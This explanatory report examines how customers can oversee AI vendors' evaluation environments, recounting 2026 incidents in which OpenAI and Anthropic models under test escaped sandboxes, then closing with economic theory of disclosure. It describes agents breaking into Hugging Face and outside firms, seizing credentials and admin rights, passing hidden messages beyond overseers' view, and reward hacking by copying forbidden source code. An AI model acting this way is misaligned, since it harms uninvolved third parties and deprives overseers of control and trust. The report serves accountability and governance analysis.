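# Customer Oversight of AI Vendors' Internal Evaluation Environments

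## What an internal evaluation environment is, and how it can affect a vendor's customers

Vendors are companies that develop large AI models and test them before selling access to them. Their customers, or buyers, are organisations that pay to use the models, directly or through a reseller. Laws often call these organisations deployers. Vendors do much of their testing in an internal evaluation environment, a set of computers, networks and tools that they keep separate from the production environment, which delivers the finished product to customers.

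In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had escaped such an environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nine days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. These are containment failures, in which a model under test reaches systems the vendor meant to keep it away from. The organisations that pay for these models had no part in the tests, but such a failure can still affect them.

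### Why vendors test with safeguards off

A vendor tests a model before release largely to learn what it can do and therefore what protection it needs. One of OpenAI's tests is ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that it uses such results to design the safeguards for release.

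Those safeguards around the model that customers buy include classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own) and monitoring. A test run through all of them would measure the safeguards and the model together. If the model failed a hacking task, the tester could not tell whether it lacked the skill or a classifier had blocked it. Safeguards sometimes fail after release, so a vendor wants to know what the model could do without them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no vendor can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

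Vendors remove different safeguards in different tests, so the phrase "with reduced safeguards" tells a buyer little about how a model was tested. OpenAI's models ran without the production classifiers, the product's system prompt or "auto-review", a system in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public notice of the incident that the models also had "reduced cyber refusals", which made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. On some runs, OpenAI let them reason for far longer than its products allow. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring against misuse, but they kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

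The case for testing this way seems sound, but it depends almost entirely on containment. Anthropic accepts this and calls such testing safe only if the vendor contains the evaluation properly.

### Sandboxes, package services and network boundaries

The basic tool of containment is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching anything outside it. The idea is much older than today's AI models. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists definitions going back to 2000. One describes a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that prevents potentially malicious software from using any resource without authorisation.

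OpenAI's version gave each test run its own container, a sealed-off compartment on a shared machine. Inside the container, the model had a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software. It needed these because the tests measure the abilities of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating tools.

Programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers normally download from public registries on the internet. OpenAI did not want test machines to contact those registries directly, so it ran a package service. This internal server, built on a product called Artifactory, fetched packages and kept copies for the containers to use. Some workloads could also read web content through a second controlled service.

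The network boundary is the set of rules governing which addresses a container's traffic may reach. OpenAI controlled it separately from the containers and varied its strictness by workload. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or packages. OpenAI says the arrangement balanced security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

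The package service was the weak point in this design. A container with no direct connection to the internet could still connect to a server that had one, and in July 2026 that server became the models' main route to the internet. A customer accurately told that the containers had "no direct internet access" would have learned little about whether a model could get online.

An "internal" evaluation environment can belong to an outside company. Anthropic's three incidents arose in or around an environment belonging to Irregular, which builds and helps run security tests for Anthropic. A customer's questions about testing may therefore concern a company with which the customer has no contract.

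### Training, staff use and production

Evaluation is easy to confuse with three neighbouring activities.

Training changes a model, while an evaluation is meant to measure it without changing it. Much of the relevant training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward for success and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Training and evaluation can share infrastructure. OpenAI's container service hosted both, and agents in training runs were already misusing the package service in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

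An employee who has an unreleased model write code is using it for work rather than testing it, and the model may have permissions that no customer's copy has, such as permission to change the company's own systems. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), vendors keep their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, and the paper counts safety testing as part of this period of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. This definition is based on access, so it is less clear whether it includes testing. Whether a promise or a law about "internal use" covers the evaluation environment therefore depends on whose definition it follows.

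Customers know the model in production, where they reach it through a metered interface with the release safeguards in place. Evidence about that setting does not carry over to the others. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It has since required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

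### How a failure can reach a buyer

Customers probably think first of the risk to their own data. A vendor holds customers' prompts, files and account details, along with the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that open the systems storing them. If a test environment connects to those systems, a model that escapes may reach them. On 19 July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI obtained tokens for the service that stores secrets for the company's cloud systems and for the service that controls who may use those systems. OpenAI reports no impact on customer data, and it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Anthropic reports that its evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data.

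A buyer may also be the outside party that the model attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, code that a Claude model had released ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model took that company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure, although it had not known that the company existed. In another test, the fictional target shared its name with a real firm's web address, and the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of that firm's production data. Anthropic does not disclose whether either firm was a customer, but both were affected by chance, and a contract with Anthropic would not have protected them. Hugging Face did use commercial models. When it began to analyse the break-in, it first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the material looked like an attack.

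An incident can also affect a buyer through its other suppliers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, while the company was still working out whether the intruder had affected customer or partner data. Any business that kept models or datasets there therefore had tokens to replace and activity to review, whichever AI vendor it bought from. OpenAI was one such business. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask about its own data, and didn't find evidence that its own models might be responsible until 20 July.

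A buyer can also lose the service, or wait longer for the next version. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of a reported jailbreak of the released Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available again. This case did not involve a test environment, but a government alarmed by a containment failure in one could presumably cut off a model just as abruptly.

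Containment failure has demonstrably caused delays. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Test results can also slow a product when nothing escapes. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI held back its upcoming model Astra because internal evaluations could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Existing products kept running throughout.

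Lastly, behaviour that a model learns in training may survive into the product, which is slower and harder to observe than the other routes. In one case OpenAI found, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got hold of the original and copied it. It received the reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the incident and found that this kind of cheating had increased as training went on. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, took part in the Hugging Face incident in a version with reduced safeguards, although a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage. OpenAI also found that agents had learned to improvise channels for talking to one another during the training of "some OpenAI models", so this behaviour was not limited to the prototype.

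It is uncertain how much of this reaches customers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, and the tendency to attack out-of-bounds infrastructure could fall to less than one percent of its earlier level. This suggests that much of the protection comes from the prompt and software around the model, so a buyer who builds an application with its own instructions and tools may not see the same reduction.

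### Seeing, governing and auditing

All of these routes involve an information asymmetry, in which the vendor knows things about its testing that matter to the buyer but that the buyer cannot check. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which is about legal disputes, identifies seven sources of such asymmetry, including the model itself, the training data, design documents, logs and technical infrastructure. A customer can learn a little about the model by sending requests to the released version and studying the answers, but the vendor keeps the test environment's run logs and network settings.

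A buyer who wants to narrow the gap could be asking for any of three things: to see, which means receiving information about the testing; to govern, which means setting conditions that the vendor must meet; or to audit, which means checking the vendor's claims against evidence, either directly or through someone independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "audit" for assessments that draw on non-public information, partly because vendors may use some dangerous systems only in-house, and tests of public products would miss these. OpenAI's research prototype was one such system, so customers could not have bought it and tried it out.

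People disagree about how much a buyer should govern. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the vendor should decide whether to release or scale up a model, because it sees evidence of danger first, and that the buyer should decide what the model may do inside the buyer's own business, such as who may receive a file. On this view, the vendor's hidden knowledge is a reason to send customers better warnings and evaluation results, but it doesn't entitle the vendor to make its customers' decisions or give customers a say over the vendor's laboratory.

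In practice, a customer can easily have visibility, governance or an audit without the other two. One example is a vendor's claim that its test machines cannot reach the internet. A customer who read OpenAI's notice of 21 July could see how the environment was supposed to work and roughly how it had failed, but had no say in the design and no access to the logs behind the account. If the customer's contract forbade internet access during hacking tests, the customer would be governing the environment, at least on paper, but might never learn whether the vendor complied. If an independent auditor inspected the connections and reported only that they passed, the customer would have an audit but would see almost nothing of the environment and could not demand a change to it.

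Anthropic's incidents show why the check matters even when the vendor is honest. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that there was no internet access, and both Anthropic and Irregular believed this. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the earliest incidents date from April, about three months before either company noticed. If a customer had asked in May whether the test machines were sealed off, Anthropic would probably have said yes and believed it.

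## The 2026 incidents: what the vendors knew and what their customers could know

Anthropic would have given that wrong answer in good faith. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut, because some of its staff saw warning signs about eight weeks before the company told the public anything. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, which ends with a log timed to the minute, and from its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

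### The OpenAI incident, date by date

In this table a "customer" is an organisation that pays for OpenAI's models and reads what is public. OpenAI may have briefed some large customers privately, although it mentions no such briefings in its published accounts.

| What happened | What OpenAI knew | What a customer could know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May: agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in the package service. | OpenAI reports no alert. | Nothing |
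| 26 May: agents used the package service to reach the internet. | Around this date an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. | Nothing |
| 26–27 June: agents in an ExploitGym test took administrator rights over the package service. | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. | Nothing |
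| 4–5 July: the agents' activity overloaded the package service and caused an outage. | Responders opened a security incident, found signs of an administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. | Nothing |
| 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day. | OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. | Nothing |
| 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | OpenAI reports no alert. | Nothing |
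| 16 July: Hugging Face published its notice. | OpenAI learned of the break-in and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody had said whose. |
| 19 July: agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. | A security tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests. They saw no link to Hugging Face yet. | No more than on 16 July |
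| 20 July: OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials. | OpenAI concluded that its own models were probably the intruders. | No more than on 16 July |
| 21 July: OpenAI published its first notice. | Its investigation had just begun. | OpenAI's models had done it, during a test with reduced safeguards. |
| 28–29 July: OpenAI updated the notice. | It was still finding other accounts that its models had used. | The models had used four accounts on other services. OpenAI named its outside advisers. |
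| 26 August: OpenAI published its full report. | It had reconstructed events back to April. | Staff had seen signs in late May, and had let a run continue after the alert of 27 June. |

### When OpenAI knew

The middle column treats OpenAI as a single party, but different parts of the company knew different things. The team in late May had seen the two behaviors that mattered, agents passing messages and agents reaching the internet. The responders on 27 June had gone further and linked a network alert to a particular test. Yet OpenAI says the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the outage a week later. It does not explain how the 27 June finding failed to reach them, and says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs.

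Those leaders seem to have treated the outage as a software fault. They removed a shared credential, blocked the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the Artifactory software. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference in August that it had thought the matter closed. Agents reached an outside website again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within a day of the tests resuming.

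There are at least four defensible dates for when OpenAI "knew": late May, 27 June, 5 July and 20 July. The public notice came on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first of these dates and one day after the last. The most telling date is probably 27 June, because by then people responsible for responding had a broadly correct explanation and decided that the run could continue. OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

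In July, outsiders could not have worked out how long OpenAI took to recognise the escaped agents as its own. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a client note from the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, used press reports to estimate a delay of roughly ten days. According to OpenAI's later log, the delay was 12 days counting from 8 July, or 55 days counting from 26 May, when agents first got out through the package service.

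The strangest entry is for 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the safety of its own data. Two days later the security tool flagged odd behaviour in OpenAI's research systems, and responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had left behind. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials replaced, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after its own intruder. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail of the affair.

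If someone had asked OpenAI that day whether its models were involved, it would presumably have given an honest but wrong answer, as Anthropic would have in May. Much of the evidence was already in OpenAI's systems, but nobody had put it together. A right to question the vendor would have been of little use that week.

### Disclosure in instalments

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it linked the intrusion to its own models, and told the public the day after, but the details took much longer. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, and that the next day a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face published first. Its technical reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July, eleven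 days after its first notice. OpenAI contributed to it, then added seven bullet points to its own notice. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) listed when OpenAI realised its models were responsible among the things still unknown.

The events before July became public even more slowly. Lowenstein Sandler's note relays a Reuters report that an agent had left notes for later agents during earlier testing, so an attentive customer had a hint by late July. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the date OpenAI began the training run in question, 7 May, became public in a talk at Black Hat on 5 August. Willison's timeline of that talk doesn't include the team that noticed in late May or the alert of 27 June. Customers had to wait until 26 August to learn about either.

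Five weeks may not be too long for an investigation that reviewed millions of model runs, but customers were making decisions in the meantime, and the early statements were easy to misread. On 28 July OpenAI stated that no model "planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part but was already on sale. Forlini took the statement to mean that none of the models involved was intended for the public.

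The same sentence covered only Hugging Face. In the August report, OpenAI disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next product, had taken part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The model was separate from Astra and had different post-training (the late stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour), and OpenAI never meant to release it. But a company planning to buy Astra would surely have wanted to know this in July.

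### The statement about customer data

OpenAI assured its customers in both documents of 26 August that the activity "had no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability". It had not mentioned customer data in the notice of 21 July or the updates of 28 and 29 July, so for five weeks a customer relying on that page could not tell whether their data had been affected.

OpenAI does not set out the evidence for the statement in one place. The statement presumably rests on the separation between the research environment where the tests ran and the systems that serve customers, and on OpenAI's reconstruction of what the agents did. The separation is weaker support than it sounds, because on 19 July agents got well beyond the test environment. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen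 credentials to read 956 of the secrets stored for OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI identifies a few of these, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. It does not say what most of the others gave access to, or how it established that none led to customer data.

Customers therefore have to rely mostly on the reconstruction. They have some reason to trust its conclusion, because by every published account the agents were looking for answers to a hacking test, and customers' prompts and files would not have helped them. OpenAI also states here that there was no harm, whereas on other points it writes only that it "found no evidence" of harm. The firmer wording could reflect stronger evidence or looser drafting, and customers cannot tell which.

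In its update of 29 July, OpenAI said that the work of CrowdStrike and its other outside advisers covered the models' actions inside its own network and Hugging Face's, and the impact on other third parties. OpenAI did not list customer data, although a review of its network would probably have touched on it. According to the technical report, CrowdStrike was retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way, partly because it can help them keep the findings confidential if someone sues. The report includes no statement from CrowdStrike.

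OpenAI let the other outside reviewers study a different question, how the agents had behaved. These reviewers were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, ending six days before agents read the secrets. OpenAI's statement about customer data may well be true, but customers have only the company's word and the name of a reputable adviser to rely on.

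### Hugging Face, Modal and the other outside accounts

Hugging Face's customers heard about the break-in before OpenAI's customers did. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face told them that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It had not finished checking customer data, and promised to contact affected parties directly. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the attack, and as of 20 July press coverage such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) did not identify it either. One reader asked in a comment under the notice whether there was a feed that would announce future security incidents.

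The intrusion reached some users' private data. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. They also read rows from private datasets and took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Agents running on GPT-5.6 copied a small number of private rows into a public dataset. Much of the user data OpenAI describes was test material for hacking benchmarks, which the agents were looking for. Hugging Face may have told the affected users early and privately. Everyone else could read these details about six weeks after the intrusion, in the report from OpenAI, whose models had carried it out.

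Modal, which rents out computing power, had a smaller role. One of its customers was running a hacking benchmark there and had left the application open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI's agents took over that customer's container and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Early reports suggested that Modal itself had been hacked, but Hugging Face corrected its account on 29 July, and Modal has said that its platform and the isolation between its customers held. The harmed party was therefore Modal's customer, whose own mistake let the agents in but who had no more reason than anyone else to expect a break-in by a model being tested at OpenAI.

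Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services that the models had entered using credentials already exposed online. The models used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly. In its August report, it names Modal but calls another of the services only "Organization 1", where it found no evidence of effects beyond a single user account. Withholding the name may be fair to that company, but the service's other customers cannot tell that the incident involved a service they use.

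### Monitoring of the tests

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, along with its actions, for signs of misconduct. These monitors might have caught all this earlier, but OpenAI was not running them on the evaluations in this incident. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from ordinary security and systems monitoring, which picked up network traffic, an outage and unusual use of credentials.

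OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it after the event and had tuned its monitors for retrospective reviews to detect this kind of behaviour.

A missing alarm was only part of the trouble, since an alarm did go off on 27 June and the run continued. A more relevant change is OpenAI's new rule that staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the default on 27 June would have been to stop, if someone had classed the alert as that severe.

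Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up published on 31 August, concedes that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For the rest, it generally ran automated checks afterwards on a sample of the transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did), so it could miss problems in tests outside the sample.

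### Anthropic and its testing partner

OpenAI's notice of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after it found the first suspicious transcripts, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. They involved six runs and three outside organisations, with four of the runs affecting the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

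The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything, whereas in the Hugging Face case the victim caught the intruder within days. Anthropic told the victims three days after 24 July and the public six days after. For both vendors, most of the delay came before they understood what had happened, so a promise to report incidents promptly would have shortened it very little.

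Anthropic attributes the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point, clarifying that the models had not "escaped". Irregular told Axios that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" and that its own investigation was continuing. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

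That is a decent attitude, but it leaves Anthropic's customers with a single source of information. Without a contract with Irregular, they have no standing to ask how it set up the machines or whether it tests other vendors' models on similar ones.

Irregular was not the only outside tester. By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to practices that include no internet access by default, a sandbox check before each evaluation, written limits on what the model may touch, and real-time monitoring. Anthropic does not name these organisations or say how many there are. Some of its early-access partners also work with models whose safeguards are reduced. A customer could not have compiled a full list of the places where Claude models were running with reduced safeguards.

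Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's disposition to act as its developers intend. By 31 August it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in which models that saw evidence of the real internet may have explained it away, and the second was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The later explanation is more worrying for customers because the model's disposition may carry over into the product they use, whereas a badly configured test machine stays at the testing firm. Anthropic says, however, that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

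Anthropic's assurance about customer data differs in kind from OpenAI's. Anthropic says its test machines are separated from its customers' data, which is a claim about how the systems are built. If this is right, no model could have reached the data whatever it tried, which would be better than a finding that no model did. But it is still the vendor's description of a test environment, and Anthropic published the same post because an earlier description of a test environment was false. At the end of August, METR's independent review was still being planned.

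### How often this happens

These reports show that the gap between vendor and customer is real, and that it lasted roughly eight weeks or more in one case and three months or more in the other. They also give a frequency of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, though that figure may be less reassuring than it sounds.

That figure supports only weak conclusions. Four of the six runs came from a single badly chosen company name, so they are closer to one accident than to four. The count also includes only what the search could recognise. Anthropic later ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, but it found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to harm outside. The count also excludes tests that other people run on Anthropic's models. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government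 body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, in which the model had deliberately been given internet access.

OpenAI has published no comparable total. In July it mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations" and said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion. Without the number of runs OpenAI examined, a customer can't calculate an incident rate.

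The known incidents are only those that somebody caught, and there may be others. Hugging Face's automated detection spotted the intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not spotted theirs. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had gone public. If OpenAI's agents had picked a target with weaker detection and set off no alarm on 19 July, the April incidents might still be unread in Anthropic's transcripts. Anthropic has urged other developers to search their records in the same way. Until they do so and publish the results, customers cannot tell whether a vendor that has reported no incidents contained its tests well or never looked.

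## Economic theory of why vendors stay silent and underinvest in containment

Economists have studied sellers' silence for about half a century, mostly in markets such as used cars and company shares. Their models show when a buyer should read silence as bad news and why an honest and competent vendor might still spend too little on containment.

### Hidden quality and hidden action

Hidden quality is a fact about the product that already exists when the parties make their deal and that only the seller knows. The classic example comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). Suppose the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so every car sells at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than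 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. A lower price keeps more of the good cars off the market, and the same problem appears at every price, so nobody trades.

Companies buy AI models, so this market has not collapsed. Buyers can try the released product, and containment is only one of the things they care about. But Akerlof's remark about incentives still applies. When buyers judge sellers by the average, most of the return to good quality goes to the whole group of sellers. A vendor that seals its test machines well makes AI vendors in general look slightly safer, and can charge very little extra for it.

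Hidden action is something the seller does, or fails to do, after the deal and out of the buyer's sight. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes the standard model, which comes from Bengt Holmström. One party hires another and sees the profit but not the effort. Profit depends on both effort and luck, so a bad result could come from low effort or bad luck. If the hirer could see the effort, the contract could specify it and pay a fixed fee. When the hirer can't see it, nobody can enforce such a term, so pay has to depend on results, and the hired party bears some of the risk.

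In a testing environment, the hidden qualities include which servers a container can reach, whether research systems hold credentials for customer systems, and which outside firms run tests. The hidden actions include reading alerts, pausing runs, checking the sandbox before each test, and reviewing transcripts. An inspector might have spotted the weakness in OpenAI's package service, a hidden quality, before a customer signed, but could not have predicted a hidden action such as the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

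The open internet connection at Irregular fits Akerlof's model less well, because his sellers know what they are selling, whereas Anthropic didn't know about the connection either. This difference affects how a buyer should interpret a vendor's silence.

### Why silence should unravel

A good vendor that buyers mistake for an average one can correct them by showing its evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that when one seller does this, others are pushed to disclose too. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If a box is labeled "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A box with no label presumably holds none.

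The same reasoning applies to containment. Suppose vendors' containment quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, where each score is the price a fully informed buyer would pay. If every vendor is silent, buyers pay the average, 50, so vendors above 50 gain by proving their quality. The remaining silent vendors then average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. The average falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only the worst vendor has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked here, customers would not need audit rights, because vendors would disclose everything voluntarily and buyers could treat silence as a sign of the worst containment.

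Unravelling depends on several premises, including that disclosures are true and that somebody can check them. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. A vendor's claim that "our tests are securely contained" is closer to the promise about happiness. A specific claim about network settings can in principle be checked, but only by someone with access to the network.

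Disclosure must also cost nothing, and the information must take no time or effort to explain. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who would have to give a patient years of medical training before the patient could appreciate the doctor's research. Many customers would similarly need training to understand a vendor's network diagrams.

The argument that sellers will disclose what they know assumes that buyers know the seller has the information. This holds for an apple seller who has counted the apples, if the buyer is sure of the count having been done. It did not hold for Anthropic in May 2026, because the company had not gathered the equivalent information about its internal evaluation environments.

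Finally, Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires buyers to detect any withholding and respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst. A customer who has never thought about test environments will not be sceptical about them. In the single-seller model in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), disclosure becomes less likely as the share of buyers unaware of a possible harm grows. Before July 2026 that share was probably large.

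*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how sceptical buyers of AI are. In each of ten rounds, participants could delegate a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without any information about quality, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly over the rounds. This behaviour is far from extreme scepticism. Showing participants each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones, even though it left out a second aspect of quality. A corporate purchasing team is presumably more careful than the participants were, but it has less information, since the participants saw how their choices turned out.

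### When disclosure is costly

The earliest fix to the theory adds a cost of disclosure. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents the version that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. For example, on the same scale from 0 to 100, proving one's quality might cost 20.

Let P be what buyers pay a silent vendor. A vendor of quality x gets x − 20 if it discloses and P if it does not, so it discloses when x is at least T = P + 20. The silent vendors are then spread evenly between 0 and T, and their average quality is T/2. Buyers who reason correctly pay that average, so P = T/2. Substituting this into T = P + 20 gives T = 40 and P = 20.

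Vendors below 40 therefore stay silent, and buyers value them at 20. Half of these silent vendors are better than buyers assume. A vendor at 35 would get only 15 after paying 20 for proof, so it accepts the buyers' valuation of 20. If the cost of proof rises to 50, no vendor discloses.

Smith points out that disclosure is a pure loss to sellers as a group. In this example, buyers pay 50 on average whether or not anyone discloses, because the good vendors' gains equal the silent ones' losses. With disclosure, 60% of vendors spend 20 each on proof, so the average vendor ends up with 38. Before learning their own quality, vendors would all prefer a rule against disclosure. An industry can be slow to develop a habit of disclosure without any conspiracy.

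Disclosing a containment failure might mean hiring outside investigators and lawyers, facing lawsuits and removing details that would help attackers. It might also help a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI developer that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn people. The warning lets others protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the developer is ahead, and the rival may speed up. A developer with a bigger lead has more to lose from this, so it stays silent more often.

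Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose 60% of developers with such evidence are far ahead, and a rival will speed up only if it thinks a developer that warns is at least 50% likely to be far ahead. A warning is worth 2 to the developer and costs anything from 0 to 10 to prepare. If the rival speeds up, a developer that is far ahead loses 2 and any other loses 1. In Ding's solution, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Developers that are far ahead then warn 10% of the time and the others 15%, so exactly half of those that warn are far ahead. Buyers would be least likely to get a warning from the vendors with the most capable models, whose containment matters most.

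Ding's model concerns dangerous capabilities rather than escapes, but the two overlap. When OpenAI told customers in its July notice that its containment had failed, it also revealed to competitors that its models could break into Hugging Face.

The basic example assumes that every vendor faces the same disclosure cost of 20 and that the worst vendor is worth 0. Neither assumption is very realistic. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) lets the cost vary between firms in ways outsiders cannot see. It also shows that a positive cost does not always produce silence. If disastrous outcomes are common enough, buyers will pay so little for a silent seller that almost any seller would rather pay for proof. A vendor whose test models might get into its customers' systems could be worth much less than 0 to a buyer, so the example may overstate the appeal of silence.

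### When the vendor may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have any information. According to *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors who hear nothing can't tell whether management has no information or has bad news.

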